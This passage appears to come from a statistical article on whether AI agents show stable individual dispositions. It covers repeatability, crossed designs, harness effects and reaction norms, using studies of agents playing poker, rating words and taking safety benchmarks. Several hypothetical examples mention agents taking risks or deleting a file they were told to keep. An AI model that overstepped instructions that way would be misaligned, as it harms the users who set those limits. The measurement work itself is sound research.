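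A permutation test measures this risk for a particular data set. In the worked example, the researcher shuffles the checkpoint labels among the fifty scores, recalculates R, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling breaks any real connection between checkpoints and scores, so the recalculated values show what chance alone produces. If fewer than 5% of them are at least as high as the real R, chance is an unlikely explanation. The way the labels are shuffled has to fit the study's design. For example, if one judge is harsher than the other, the researcher should shuffle labels only among runs that the same judge scored.

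A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true R. Biologists often compute one by parametric bootstrapping, a method described in the guide to the rptR software on CRAN, an archive of statistical packages. The software fits the model, then repeatedly simulates new data from the estimated variances, with the same number of individuals and runs, and refits the model each time. The middle 95% of the resulting R values form the interval.

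For the worked example, the standard formula for normally distributed scores gives a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.88. The checkpoints clearly differ, but R could be anywhere from moderate to very high. If the estimated variances stayed the same, fifty runs of each checkpoint would narrow the interval only to 0.48–0.87, because there would still be only ten checkpoints for estimating V_among. Thirty checkpoints with five runs each would narrow it further, to 0.52–0.80, with 150 runs instead of 500.

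Field studies have the same limits. McKee, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Predator hunting modes induce varied selection pressures on prey personality*, tested 165 wild cotton rats in Florida, but only 64 of them more than once. A rat tested once provides no direct evidence about variation within individuals. The time a rat took to leave a tunnel had a repeatability of 0.27 (interval 0.07 to 0.45). They counted a behaviour as repeatable only if its repeatability was above 0.2 and the interval excluded zero.

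Tests and intervals can disagree in borderline cases. In the youngest finches that Wuerz and Krüger studied, boldness had a repeatability of 0.28 and a p-value of 0.018, but the interval reached zero, so they treated the result as non-significant. This caution was sensible because they calculated 75 repeatabilities across behaviours, ages and sexes. At a 5% threshold, about four would be significant by chance even if no birds differed consistently. A study that screens AI agents for dozens of traits also needs to account for such false positives.

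### How repeatable animals are

*The repeatability of behaviour* (Bell, Hankison and Laskowski, 2009) provides the usual benchmark. It collected 759 estimates of repeatability (R) from 114 studies of 98 species, with an average of 0.37 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.38). Most studies had measured each animal twice. The number of measurements per animal had no detectable effect on R, as expected, since R describes a single measurement.

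Repeatability differed widely between behaviours. Mating behaviour, choice of habitat and aggression were the most repeatable, and migration, mate preference and activity were the least. This order does not hold for every species. In *Active crocodiles are less sociable*, a ten-year study of 118 estuarine crocodiles, activity was the most repeatable behaviour, at 0.37, and sociability the least, at 0.13. Wuerz and Krüger cite a second meta-analysis with an average repeatability of 0.48.

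The average of 0.37 is only a rough standard for AI agents. Of the 759 estimates, 475 came from courtship and mate preference and only 34 from responses to predators, the category that included risk-taking. Bell and colleagues also left out yes/no behaviours, so we can't use their average to judge whether an R of 0.05 for deleting a file is low. The average does show that biologists take individual differences seriously even when nearly two-thirds of the variation lies within individuals.

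Repeatability also tends to fall as the time between tests grows. Bell and colleagues found this effect only after they removed two studies, of 972 and 1,318 animals, which carried far more weight than the others (the other studies averaged 39 animals). An effect found by dropping studies after seeing the result is weak evidence by itself, but later papers report the same pattern. *Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of reactions to unfamiliar objects, reports higher repeatability in short-term studies than in long-term ones. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, the repeatability of exploration was 0.80 and 0.56 over short intervals, but 0.48 and 0.36 over long ones.

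Repeatability declines faster over time for some behaviours than for others. Among the finches, exploration had a repeatability of 0.37 to 0.48 when the tests were a few weeks apart, but only 0.10 between the first and last rounds, almost a year apart. Fearlessness still had a repeatability of 0.50 over that longer interval.

Animals age, mature and learn between tests, whereas a checkpoint's weights stay the same. A longer interval between tests should therefore affect a checkpoint's behaviour only if its surroundings change, for example if tools are updated or websites change. An agent with lasting memory can also change because of what it has stored, so the animal evidence is more relevant to it.

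### Common misreadings

R depends on the population sampled as well as the behaviour measured. If a researcher adds one reckless checkpoint to ten cautious ones, R will rise, although none of the ten has changed. A high R can also mislead when it reflects differences between models rather than between checkpoints of the same model. Suppose the ten checkpoints in the worked example came from two models, five from each, and all five checkpoints of a model behaved alike. If the two models' averages were 0.27 apart, V_among would still be 0.02 and R would still be 0.67. A separate term for the model would show that the variation among checkpoints came entirely from the difference between models.

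Researchers who study animals have to make the same choice. Lartigue, Yalaoui and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent variations in personality traits and their potential for genetic improvement*, tested parasitic wasps from 24 inbred lines, each made up of almost genetically identical insects. Their repeatability for individual wasps included the differences between lines, so it doesn't measure how much wasps within a line differ. *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* gives separate figures for birds' reactions to an unfamiliar object, 0.52 for individuals within species and 0.50 for species. Both kinds of difference were substantial, but a study needs data at each level to show this.

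A low R is easy to mistake for erratic behaviour. In the survey by Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, 69% of researchers said that repeatability measures how consistent or predictable individuals are. It does so only in comparison with how much they differ from one another. Three imaginary sets of checkpoints playing the budget game show the problem:

| Set of checkpoints | V_among | V_within | R |
|---|---|---|---|
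| Different from one another and steady | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Nearly alike and equally steady | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Different from one another and erratic | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The second and third sets have the same R but call for different conclusions. Any checkpoint in the second set is a good guide to the others, while a checkpoint in the third may stake almost nothing in one run and almost everything in the next. Only the variances distinguish the two sets, and only 27 of the 88 articles that Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues reviewed reported both.

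Testing each individual over a short period in one setting can inflate R. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that outside influences may then stay much the same for each individual while differing between individuals, so the analysis counts their effects as individual differences. Suppose an experimenter runs the first checkpoint five times on Monday, the second five times on Tuesday, and so on, while a search tool returns different results each day. If checkpoints, days and residual each have a variance of 0.01, the analysis will attribute the variance between days to the checkpoints and give an R of 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67. The correct R for runs on different days is 0.01 / 0.03, or 0.33. The experimenter can avoid this error by running every checkpoint on several days.

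If every agent is run on the same prompt on the same day, V_within leaves out any variation that other prompts or days would add. R may then be correct for that prompt but too high for agents that will meet many different prompts.

### When an ICC describes questions instead of agents

An ICC can be high even when individuals don't differ, because what it measures depends on how the researcher groups the measurements. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* reports repeatabilities for individual elephants and for social events. For retreating from another elephant, repeatability was 0.01 by individual and 0.50 by event, so whether an elephant retreated depended a good deal on the event and hardly at all on which elephant it was.

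*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) calculated ICCs for AI agents on two benchmarks: GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and FRAMES, whose answers combine facts from several documents. In the main experiments, each agent attempted every question 64 times. The paper calculated a separate ICC for each agent and grouped its attempts by question, so the "between" variance is the variance among questions in how often one agent answers correctly.

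A high ICC of this kind shows that the agent's success depends more on how hard the question is for it than on chance. It can't show whether agents differ, because each ICC is calculated from only one agent. Ten identical copies of an agent could all have a high ICC.

The ICC needs careful interpretation even as a measure of one agent's consistency. These are the results for two older OpenAI models with web search on the easiest and hardest GAIA questions. The variance within questions is calculated from the two published figures beside it.

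| GAIA level and model | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o at Level 3 because its success rate varied far more from question to question. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the higher ICC as greater consistency, but GPT-5's results on a given question varied about twice as much between attempts as GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o failed most of the hardest questions nearly every time, which left little room for variation between questions or between attempts.

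Their estimates also fell as they added attempts. For GPT-4o at Level 3, the ICC was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. They attribute this to regression to the mean, but their formula for the variance between questions does not subtract the variance that chance adds to each question's average. That omission alone would make the ICC fall from about 0.48 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64, where the error is negligible.

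Grouping the FRAMES results by system gives an R of about 0.10 on the observed scale, compared with 0.50 to 0.74 when Mustahsan and colleagues grouped them by question. The 0.10 is calculated from the accuracies of the eight systems, which ranged from 34% to 77%. It describes differences between systems, but only in accuracy, and only some of the systems had web search.

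## Separating the model from the task, the prompt and the software around it

Two agents may behave differently because they have different models, tasks, prompts or harnesses (the software around the model). Researchers often can't separate these causes using public records. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in open-source software. Of its 111 models, 93 appeared in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses had run only one model. When a model and a harness appear only with each other, the data can't show which of them is responsible for a score.

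An agent's behaviour can depend on its harness and settings as well as its model. SWE-agent gives a model 35 tools and Aider gives it none, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high in the same harness increased its average number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4. Anyone comparing logs could mistake this increase for a difference in thoroughness between two models.

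In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) had a Claude command-line agent decide whether to respond to users who challenged posts in a Reddit forum about building computers. Under its default model name, which then meant Opus 4.6, the agent declined to respond in 32% of cases. With the version fixed at Opus 4.7, it declined in 7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the harness and the system prompt rather than to Opus 4.6 being more reticent. Their breakdown is approximate, because the 32% comes from few cases and has a margin of error of about 15 points.

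### Crossing individuals with situations

In a crossed design, every individual meets every situation, preferably several times. A situation can be a task, a prompt, a harness or a combination of them. The statistical model then has more terms than the one for basic repeatability:

score = overall mean + consensus + general bias + interaction + noise

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | How a situation changes the behaviour of all individuals | Every agent takes more risks when a repair is urgent |
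| General bias | How one individual differs from the others across all situations | One agent takes more risks than the others everywhere |
| Interaction | How an individual departs, in a particular situation, from what the first two terms predict | An agent is unusually bold with servers but not with money |
| Noise | What changes when the same individual repeats the same situation | An agent stakes 40% of its budget in one run and 50% in the next |

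Suppose that, averaged over many runs, model A stakes 70% of its budget in a server-repair task and 30% in an investment task, while model B stakes 30% in both. The overall mean is 40%. The consensus (each task's difference from that mean) is +10 points for the repair task and −10 for the investment task. The general bias (each model's difference from the mean) is +10 points for A and −10 for B. Adding the repair task's consensus and A's general bias to the mean gives a predicted stake of 60%. A stakes 70%, so the other 10 points are the interaction between model and task.

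If the logs contain only A's repairs and B's investments, the raw gap between the models is 40 points, twice the true difference between their overall averages. If they contain only A's investments and B's repairs, the gap is zero. More runs of the same kind wouldn't correct either error, because a fair comparison requires each model to do both tasks.

Repeated runs are also necessary, because with a single run of each combination we can't separate interaction from noise. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, gave 18 models 21 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 score the answers. Among the nine largest models, resistance to sycophancy ranged from 0.25 to 1.00. Without an estimate of how much these scores vary between repeats or between prompts, we can't tell how much of that range reflects lasting differences. Claude Opus 4.1 was also one of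 the models tested, and it received a perfect score.

Whether the interaction counts as part of a disposition depends on the claim. General bias supports a broad claim, such as "this model takes more risks than others", while interaction supports a narrower one, such as "this model takes more risks with servers than others do". The interaction belongs to the combination of the model and what it is paired with, so researchers can assign it to either one. *MedicalHarness* (2026), for example, adds the interaction between model and harness to the harness's share of the variation.

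If all runs use one prompt, a model's general bias cannot be distinguished from its interaction with that prompt, so repeatability on one prompt may not carry over to others. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about language models that rate language learners' responses.

### How many harnesses a claim about models needs

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how well agent leaderboards support different claims. They used generalizability theory, which extends the idea of reliability to several sources of variation at once. For a ranking of models in which every model does the same tasks in the same harnesses, the formula is:

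reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×task / *t* + V_model×harness / *h* + V_rest / (*t* × *h*))

Here *t* is the number of tasks and *h* is the number of harnesses. The formula includes the interactions between models and tasks and between models and harnesses, because these can change the models' order, but it leaves out the average effects of tasks and harnesses, which raise or lower every model equally.

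Adding tasks doesn't reduce the model×harness term. Suppose V_model is 0.02 and V_model×harness is 0.01. With one harness, reliability can't exceed 0.02 / 0.03, or 0.67, however many tasks the models do. With four harnesses, the maximum rises to 0.89.

Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 benchmarks. Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and harness, had reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. When the same data were used to rank the models alone, reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. A leaderboard that is a good guide to choosing a product can therefore still be unreliable for ranking the underlying models.

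Bulut's results seem to give the model a larger role. Among the 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlapped enough to compare, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular pair for 5%. But these runs covered only ten models and ten harnesses, and the interval for the harness's share is 2% to 39%. The leaderboard also spans three years of rapid progress, so its models differ widely in ability. This makes the harness's share look small, just as adding one reckless checkpoint to a cautious group raises the group's repeatability.

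Both studies measured task success. A harness might have little effect on whether an agent can fix a bug but a large effect on whether it asks permission first, so evidence about dispositions has to come from studies of behaviour.

### Ten models rate 107,083 words

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, used a crossed design in which words served as the situations. Ten open models rated 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, funny, concrete or masculine each word is. Each model rated every word five times per scale, in a new conversation each time and at a sampling temperature of 1, which produced about 74.9 million ratings.

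Consensus accounted for an average of 32.1% of the variance, because the models broadly agreed about which words are concrete or funny. Kriegmair and Wulff call this part "trait", although personality researchers normally use that word for differences between individuals. The interaction accounted for 16.9%, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. This is how differently a model rates particular words from the other models, after removing its general bias towards high or low numbers. Noise and that general bias made up the rest.

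Noise alone can produce an apparent interaction. To measure this risk, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 data sets per scale, with the estimated consensus, bias and noise but no interaction, and analysed them in the same way. The interaction's share stayed below 0.033% in the simulated data. With so many ratings, even a trivial interaction would have passed this test, so the size of the interaction's share in the real data is more informative than its statistical significance.

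They also tested whether a model's peculiarities on different scales were connected. For each model, they predicted its word-by-word deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, then repeated the prediction using other models' deviations. On average, a model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance as those of other models. This suggests that each model interprets words in a systematic way of its own. The ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, since explaining 3% instead of 1% gives the same ratio as 60% instead of 20%.

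The analysis may count some differences in how models use the rating scale as individuality. Suppose two models rank three words identically, but one rates them 3, 5 and 7 and the other 4, 5 and 6. Because their averages are equal, the analysis counts the difference in spread as interaction rather than general bias. But spread is unlikely to explain the whole 16.9%. If models differed only in spread, other models' deviations would predict a model's deviations as well as its own do.

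A greater limitation is that the study measured word ratings rather than actions, and a model that rates "gamble" as unusually exciting may be no more willing to gamble. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when words appear in context and whether they predict behaviour. They also used only one prompt wording for each scale, so some of the interaction may depend on that wording.

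The four terms also mean something different when the scores record actions. Kriegmair and Wulff treat general bias as a response style to remove before looking for individuality, which makes sense for a model that merely prefers high numbers. But an agent that takes more risks than others in every situation has a broad disposition towards risk, and removing its general bias would remove the disposition a safety researcher wants to find.

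### Crossed experiments on cooperation and safety

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, recorded choices in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They tested every combination of five models, ten payoff sizes, five languages and four pairings of "cooperative" and "selfish" personas. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 games of ten rounds each. In every game, a model played against a copy of itself.

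Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change the strategic problem, but it did change how often the models cooperated. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across payoff sizes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ranged from 68% to 87%. Researchers who tested only one payoff size could therefore have found either model more cooperative, depending on the size, no matter how many times they repeated the experiment.

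Most of the variance among conditions came from the model and its interaction with the prompt's language, so the models differed, but partly in ways that depended on the language. The interaction between model and payoff size accounted for three times as much variance as payoff size alone. These shares describe condition averages and exclude the noise between games. Because each model played itself, its cooperation rate also reflects how it responds to a partner with the same tendencies.

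*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined behaviour closer to rule-following, testing six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three simple harnesses, which produced 60,112 usable responses. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in whether a response was safe. The model explained 1.5%, the harness 0.5%, and the interaction between the two another 0.5%.

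The small average effect of the harness hides large effects in opposite directions. One harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and combines the answers. On the sycophancy benchmark, it made Claude Opus 4.6 resist the user's opinion 16.8 percentage points less often and Llama 4 Maverick 18.8 points more often. The harness usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question, so the models were partly answering a different question. The result could be read as a change in sycophancy or as a fault in the test, but a researcher who used only this harness would have drawn different conclusions about both models.

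The model's share of 1.5% also understates how much the models differed, because each score was a single yes/no result. Among the five models that took all four benchmarks, the overall rate of safe responses ranged from 66.8% to 80.5%. Gringras estimated that a combined safety score for these five models would have a reliability of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Five models are too few to show whether a general tendency towards safe behaviour exists.

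The effect of a prompt can also depend on the model. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had models divide a sum of money between themselves and another party, and found that changing the system prompt altered how much some models gave but hardly affected Claude. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), nine models took 600 tests of whether an assistant supports its user's control over decisions. The leading models stayed at the top across four system prompts, but the order of those in the middle changed.

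*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found that changing "Now make your decision" to "Please make your decision now" had almost no average effect in cooperation games. The change could still have opposite effects in different models that cancel out in the average, as happened with harnesses in Gringras's experiment. Ruling that out would require a separate estimate for each model.

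### Six factors from the logs of 80 models

Experiments like these cover a few artificial situations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* instead looked for stable differences in logs of agents doing realistic tasks. Its method, called A-B-D (for Agent Behavioral-Data), has five steps:

1. The researchers collected 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks. They discarded runs that were too short or incomplete, and kept only models that had done at least two types of task. They then sampled at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models in 50 harnesses, covering 12 types of task.
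2. They described each run by 318 features. A language model labelled every step with actions such as planning, reasoning or executing, which gave 211 features, such as how often one planning step follows another. Word-counting software provided the other 107, such as the percentage of words that are pronouns.
3. They estimated how much each task type and harness raised or lowered each feature on average, and subtracted these effects. The calculation included a term for the AI model, so that a harness used mainly by one model would not absorb that model's habits. They left out harnesses that had run only one model.
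4. They passed the features through three filters, which kept 79 of the 318.
5. They used factor analysis, which summarises correlated features as a smaller number of dimensions, to reduce the 79 features to six factors.

| Filter | Calculation | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task type | Split each model's runs on a task type into random halves and correlate the averages | 0.7, after correcting for the halved sample | 179 |
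| Consistency across task types | Correlate models' averages on one task type with their averages on another | 0.3 | 118 |
| Differences between models | Calculate the share of variance between models (ICC) | 0.10 | 79 |

Two factors describe how models work. Planful models repeatedly state what they will do next, and deliberate models analyse each result before acting. The other four describe how models write. Talkative models use full sentences, and responsible models use words such as "we", "you" and "please". Energetic models narrate what they are checking, with cheerful interjections. Absolutist models use many negations and words such as "never" and "always".

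The researchers compared these factors with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire and found a correlation of 0.07 between extraversion and energetic behaviour. Among all the pairs with similar meanings, the strongest correlation was between agreeableness and the responsible factor. Its size was 0.20, but it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. Even if the comparison included all 80 models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.07 would be about −0.15 to 0.29. That rules out a close match between self-description and behaviour, but only just excludes the correlation of about 0.30 that the paper cites for people. Cheerful interjections also correspond only loosely to extraversion, so a weak correlation was likely even if the questionnaire measured something real.

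### Weaknesses of the evidence from logs

The third filter requires an ICC of only 0.10, a level at which 90% of the variation in a feature lies between runs of the same model, even after the adjustment for task and harness. Most of the surviving features are not far above this minimum. Their median ICC, calculated from the published values, is 0.16 for action features and 0.21 for language features. A single run is therefore a poor guide to a model's habits, but with an ICC of 0.16, the average of 30 independent runs would have a reliability of 0.85.

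Selecting features for their stability before looking for factors makes the factors likely to look stable too. Many of the features also overlap. The share of planning steps, the share of planning early in a run and the chance that planning follows planning all rise when a model plans more, so they correlate partly because of how the researchers defined them. To test the factors, the researchers left out each task type in turn and repeated the whole analysis, including the filters. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared almost unchanged all 12 times. The absolutist factor was the weakest, with no match in one repetition and a poor match in another. The main factors therefore don't depend on any single task type, but a stricter test would select the features using some models and look for the factors in others.

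The adjustment for context removes only average effects. Its formula has no interaction term for model and harness, so if a harness makes one model plan more and another plan less, that difference remains in the adjusted scores. Comparing task types may not reveal the problem, because just over half of the analysed runs come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which includes six of the 12 task types. If a model ran in the same harness on all six, any behaviour specific to that combination would recur across them and look like a trait of the model.

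The published scores seem to contain an accidental test of this. They list "claude-opus-4-5" and "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" as separate models, although the second name appears only to add a date. On the absolutist factor, one scores 2.38 and the other −0.66, a gap of about three standard deviations. If they are the same model, something other than its weights produced that gap. On the other five factors, the two entries differ by only 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, whereas two models chosen at random would typically differ by about 1.1.

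The labels behind the planful and deliberate factors are also doubtful. The researchers compared the labelling model with a human on 56 steps, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.30 overall, but only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The labelling model found each of these at least twice as often as the human did. A model may therefore score as more planful partly because its writing style looks like planning to the labelling model.

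None of the six factors measures risk-taking, cooperation or rule-following. A model that is "responsible" in this sense writes politely, but it could still delete a file it was told to keep. To measure that tendency, researchers would have to give several models the same temptations in the same set of harnesses and run every combination repeatedly.

Each "model" in the logs and the word ratings is also a single released checkpoint. Neither study compared separate training runs of the same recipe, so neither can distinguish the effect of the recipe from that of the training seed, and a crossed design alone can't fix this.

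## Reaction norms: how risk-taking changes with conditions

A crossed design treats situations as separate categories. When researchers can place the situations on a scale, such as the size of a possible loss, they can instead fit a line to each individual's behaviour along that scale. This line is the individual's reaction norm. The interaction between individual and situation then appears as a difference in slope, with some agents cutting their risk-taking sharply as the stakes rise and others hardly changing. The more cautious of two agents in a low-stakes test may therefore be the bolder one at higher stakes.

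### Height, slope and residual

The usual statistical model for reaction norms adds a slope to the model for basic repeatability:

y = (b0 + u0) + (b1 + u1)x + e

Here *y* is the score from one run and *x* is the condition, such as the level of the stakes. The average line for the whole group has height b0 where *x* is 0, and slope b1. For one individual, u0 is how far its line lies above or below the average line where *x* is 0, and u1 is how much its slope differs from the average slope. The residual, e, is the same as in the basic model. Statisticians call this a random-slope model because it treats u0 and u1 as random draws. It estimates how much each varies among individuals and whether the two are correlated.

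Individuals can differ in all three parts:

| Part of the model | Kind of difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Average tendency | One agent stakes more than another under average conditions |
| Slope | Plasticity | One agent cuts its stake more than another as the possible loss grows |
| Spread of the residuals | Predictability | One agent's stakes vary more than another's when nothing has changed |

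Dingemanse and colleagues proposed the reaction norm framework for personality and plasticity in 2010. *Correction to 'Modelling personality, plasticity and predictability in shelter dogs'* (Goold and Newberry, 2017) describes an analysis that also covers predictability.

The standard random-slope model assumes that every individual has the same residual variance, so researchers have to extend it to study predictability. For safety, predictability can matter as much as the average. Suppose two agents both stake 30% of their budget on average, one with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the other with 10. If their stakes follow a normal distribution, the steadier agent will stake more than half its budget in about 3 of every 100,000 runs, and the other in about 2 of every 100.

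### When the lines cross

Suppose agent A bets 40 − 10*x* per cent of its budget and agent B bets 25 − 2*x* per cent, where *x* is the level of the stakes. A bets more at level 1 (30% against 23%), but B bets more at level 3 (19% against 10%). The lines cross just below level 2, so which agent takes more risks depends on the stakes.

Repeatability then depends on the level at which the researcher measures. Suppose half the agents in a group behave like A and half like B. Each agent's runs at a given level have a standard deviation of 5 points, so V_within is 25.

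| Level of stakes | A | B | V_among | R at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 23% | 12.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 20% | 21% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10% | 19% | 20.25 | 0.45 |

A researcher who tested only at level 2 would conclude that the agents are practically identical. The general formula for the variance among individuals at any level is:

V_among at *x* = V_height + 2*x* × Cov + *x*² × V_slope

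Cov is the covariance between height and slope. In the example, V_height is 56.25, V_slope is 16 and Cov is −30. Cov is negative because the agents with higher lines at *x* = 0 also have steeper falls. Nakagawa and colleagues call V_among / (V_among + V_within) the conditional repeatability. They point out that when slopes differ, no single repeatability applies at every value of *x*.

An analysis that ignores the stakes can miss the difference between the agents even if it includes runs at all three levels. A averages 20% across the levels and B averages 21%, so basic repeatability would be below 0.01, even though the agents differ clearly at the lowest and highest stakes. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest calculating repeatability from V_among averaged over the range of conditions, which they call marginalised repeatability. Here the average is 10.9, which gives a repeatability of 10.9 /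 35.9, or 0.30, excluding the average effect of the stakes. The result depends on which stakes the researcher includes and how often, so the mixture should resemble what agents will meet in use.

The variance in height also depends on where the scale starts. In the example, height is measured at *x* = 0, a level that none of the agents faced, and their lines are 15 points apart there. If the researcher subtracts 2 from every value of *x*, so that 0 is the average level, the gap in height shrinks to 1 point, although the lines themselves haven't changed. Centring *x* in this way makes height easier to interpret because it then describes behaviour under average conditions.

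### Six models play poker

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured slopes of this kind by having six AI models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any number of their chips. Unlike a risk survey, the game records choices that win or lose chips. The individuals here are models, each represented by one released version.

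Each table had six seats, and players normally started with 1,000 chips. In every hand, two players make forced bets called blinds, and each player then decides whether to join the betting. Rong and colleagues recorded participation, the share of hands in which a model chose to put in chips before the first shared cards appeared, and the share in which it raised the bet at that stage.

In the baseline condition, copies of one model filled all six seats, and each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands. Participation ranged from about 18% to about 45%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were lowest, at 18% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in the middle, and GPT-5.4 was highest. Luck with the cards can't explain this range, because chance alone would give a model that joins 20% of hands on average a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across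 100-hand sessions.

The opponents may explain some of the difference between models. GPT-5.4 faced five copies of a bold player, while Gemini faced five copies of a cautious one. A second condition allowed a fairer comparison by seating all six models at the same table for another 30 sessions. Participation did not change significantly for four of them, but GPT-5.4's rose and Gemini's fell, so the two extremes moved further apart.

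Rong and colleagues interpret this as social polarisation. A simpler explanation is that both models responded to their new opponents. GPT-5.4 had moved to a more cautious table, where joining a hand is less likely to meet resistance. Gemini had moved to a bolder one, where joining a hand takes more chips because other players raise. On this reading, the shift is another reaction norm, in which the condition is how boldly the opponents play.

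### What happened when the stakes rose

Rong and colleagues raised the stakes by increasing the big blind, the larger forced bet, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Each model again played against copies of itself, for 30 sessions at each level. Rong and colleagues then fitted straight lines across the four levels, so each slope is the change in percentage points per level.

| Model | Slope for participation | Slope for raising |
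|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 |

Over the three steps, Claude's fitted participation fell by about 14 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7, while Gemini's hardly moved. If hands are roughly independent, each participation slope has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.4 is therefore much too large to be chance, but the difference between Claude and MiMo is too small to distinguish from chance. One model can also have different slopes for different kinds of risk. GPT-5.4 continued to join many hands but became much less likely to raise.

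The slopes also imply that some of the fitted lines crossed. DeepSeek started at no more than about 23%, and its line falls by nearly 12 points, so it would be at about 11% or less at the highest stakes. Gemini, the most cautious model at the baseline, stayed close to its starting level of about 18%. Someone who chose Gemini over DeepSeek because it was more cautious at low stakes would therefore have had the model that took more risks at high stakes.

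Rong and colleagues observe that a flat line can mean either that a model is well calibrated or that it is insensitive to risks that should matter. They suggest that the line may also be flat because the model is already cautious. That explanation doesn't fit Gemini well, since DeepSeek and Qwen started with nearly as little risk-taking and still became more cautious.

Whether these slopes measure attitudes to risk is less certain. The stacks stayed at 1,000 chips while the blinds grew, so each stack fell in value from 100 big blinds to 5. Skilled players change which hands they play when stacks are that short, whatever their attitude to risk. A model with a steep slope may simply know more about poker strategy. Raising the stacks in proportion to the blinds would separate the two explanations, because it would put more chips at risk without changing the strategic problem.

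The levels are also unevenly spaced. The first step multiplies the big blind by five, while each of the next two doubles it. A line fitted to the number of chips instead of the level would have different slopes and might rank the models differently.

In a further test, Rong and colleagues cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips and left the other players with 1,000. Most models became more cautious when their own stack was small, and Gemini again hardly changed. This is weaker support than it seems, because both tests largely vary stack size relative to the big blind. A player with 100 chips and a big blind of 10 has ten big blinds, the same as at the third level of the main experiment. The short-stack conditions also had only 10 runs each, too few to distinguish a change of two or three points from chance.

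### Does a risk attitude carry over to other tasks?

The poker results come from one game. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models and 100 people on three unrelated tasks:

- In the drone task, they steered a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind. Sun and colleagues counted a high share of up and down moves, compared with forward moves, as caution.
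- In the triage task, they watched a simulated patient's vital signs change and then chose one of five levels of urgency. A less urgent level counted as bolder.
- In the investment task, they divided money among assets with low, medium and high volatility. A larger share in the most volatile asset counted as bolder.

In every trial, the participant also rated the danger from 0 to 100. The rating is meant to distinguish a model that takes a risk because it rates the danger as low from one that takes the risk despite rating the danger as high. For each model and task, Sun and colleagues ran 100 trials and fitted a curve relating the danger rating to the boldness of the decision, scored from 1 to 5. They call the curve's average height the model's risk attitude and its slope the model's risk sensitivity. The curve is a reaction norm in which the condition is the model's own danger rating.

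Triage and investment produced the same ranking for risk attitude, and the drone task a different one:

| Position | Drone | Triage and investment |
|---|---|---|
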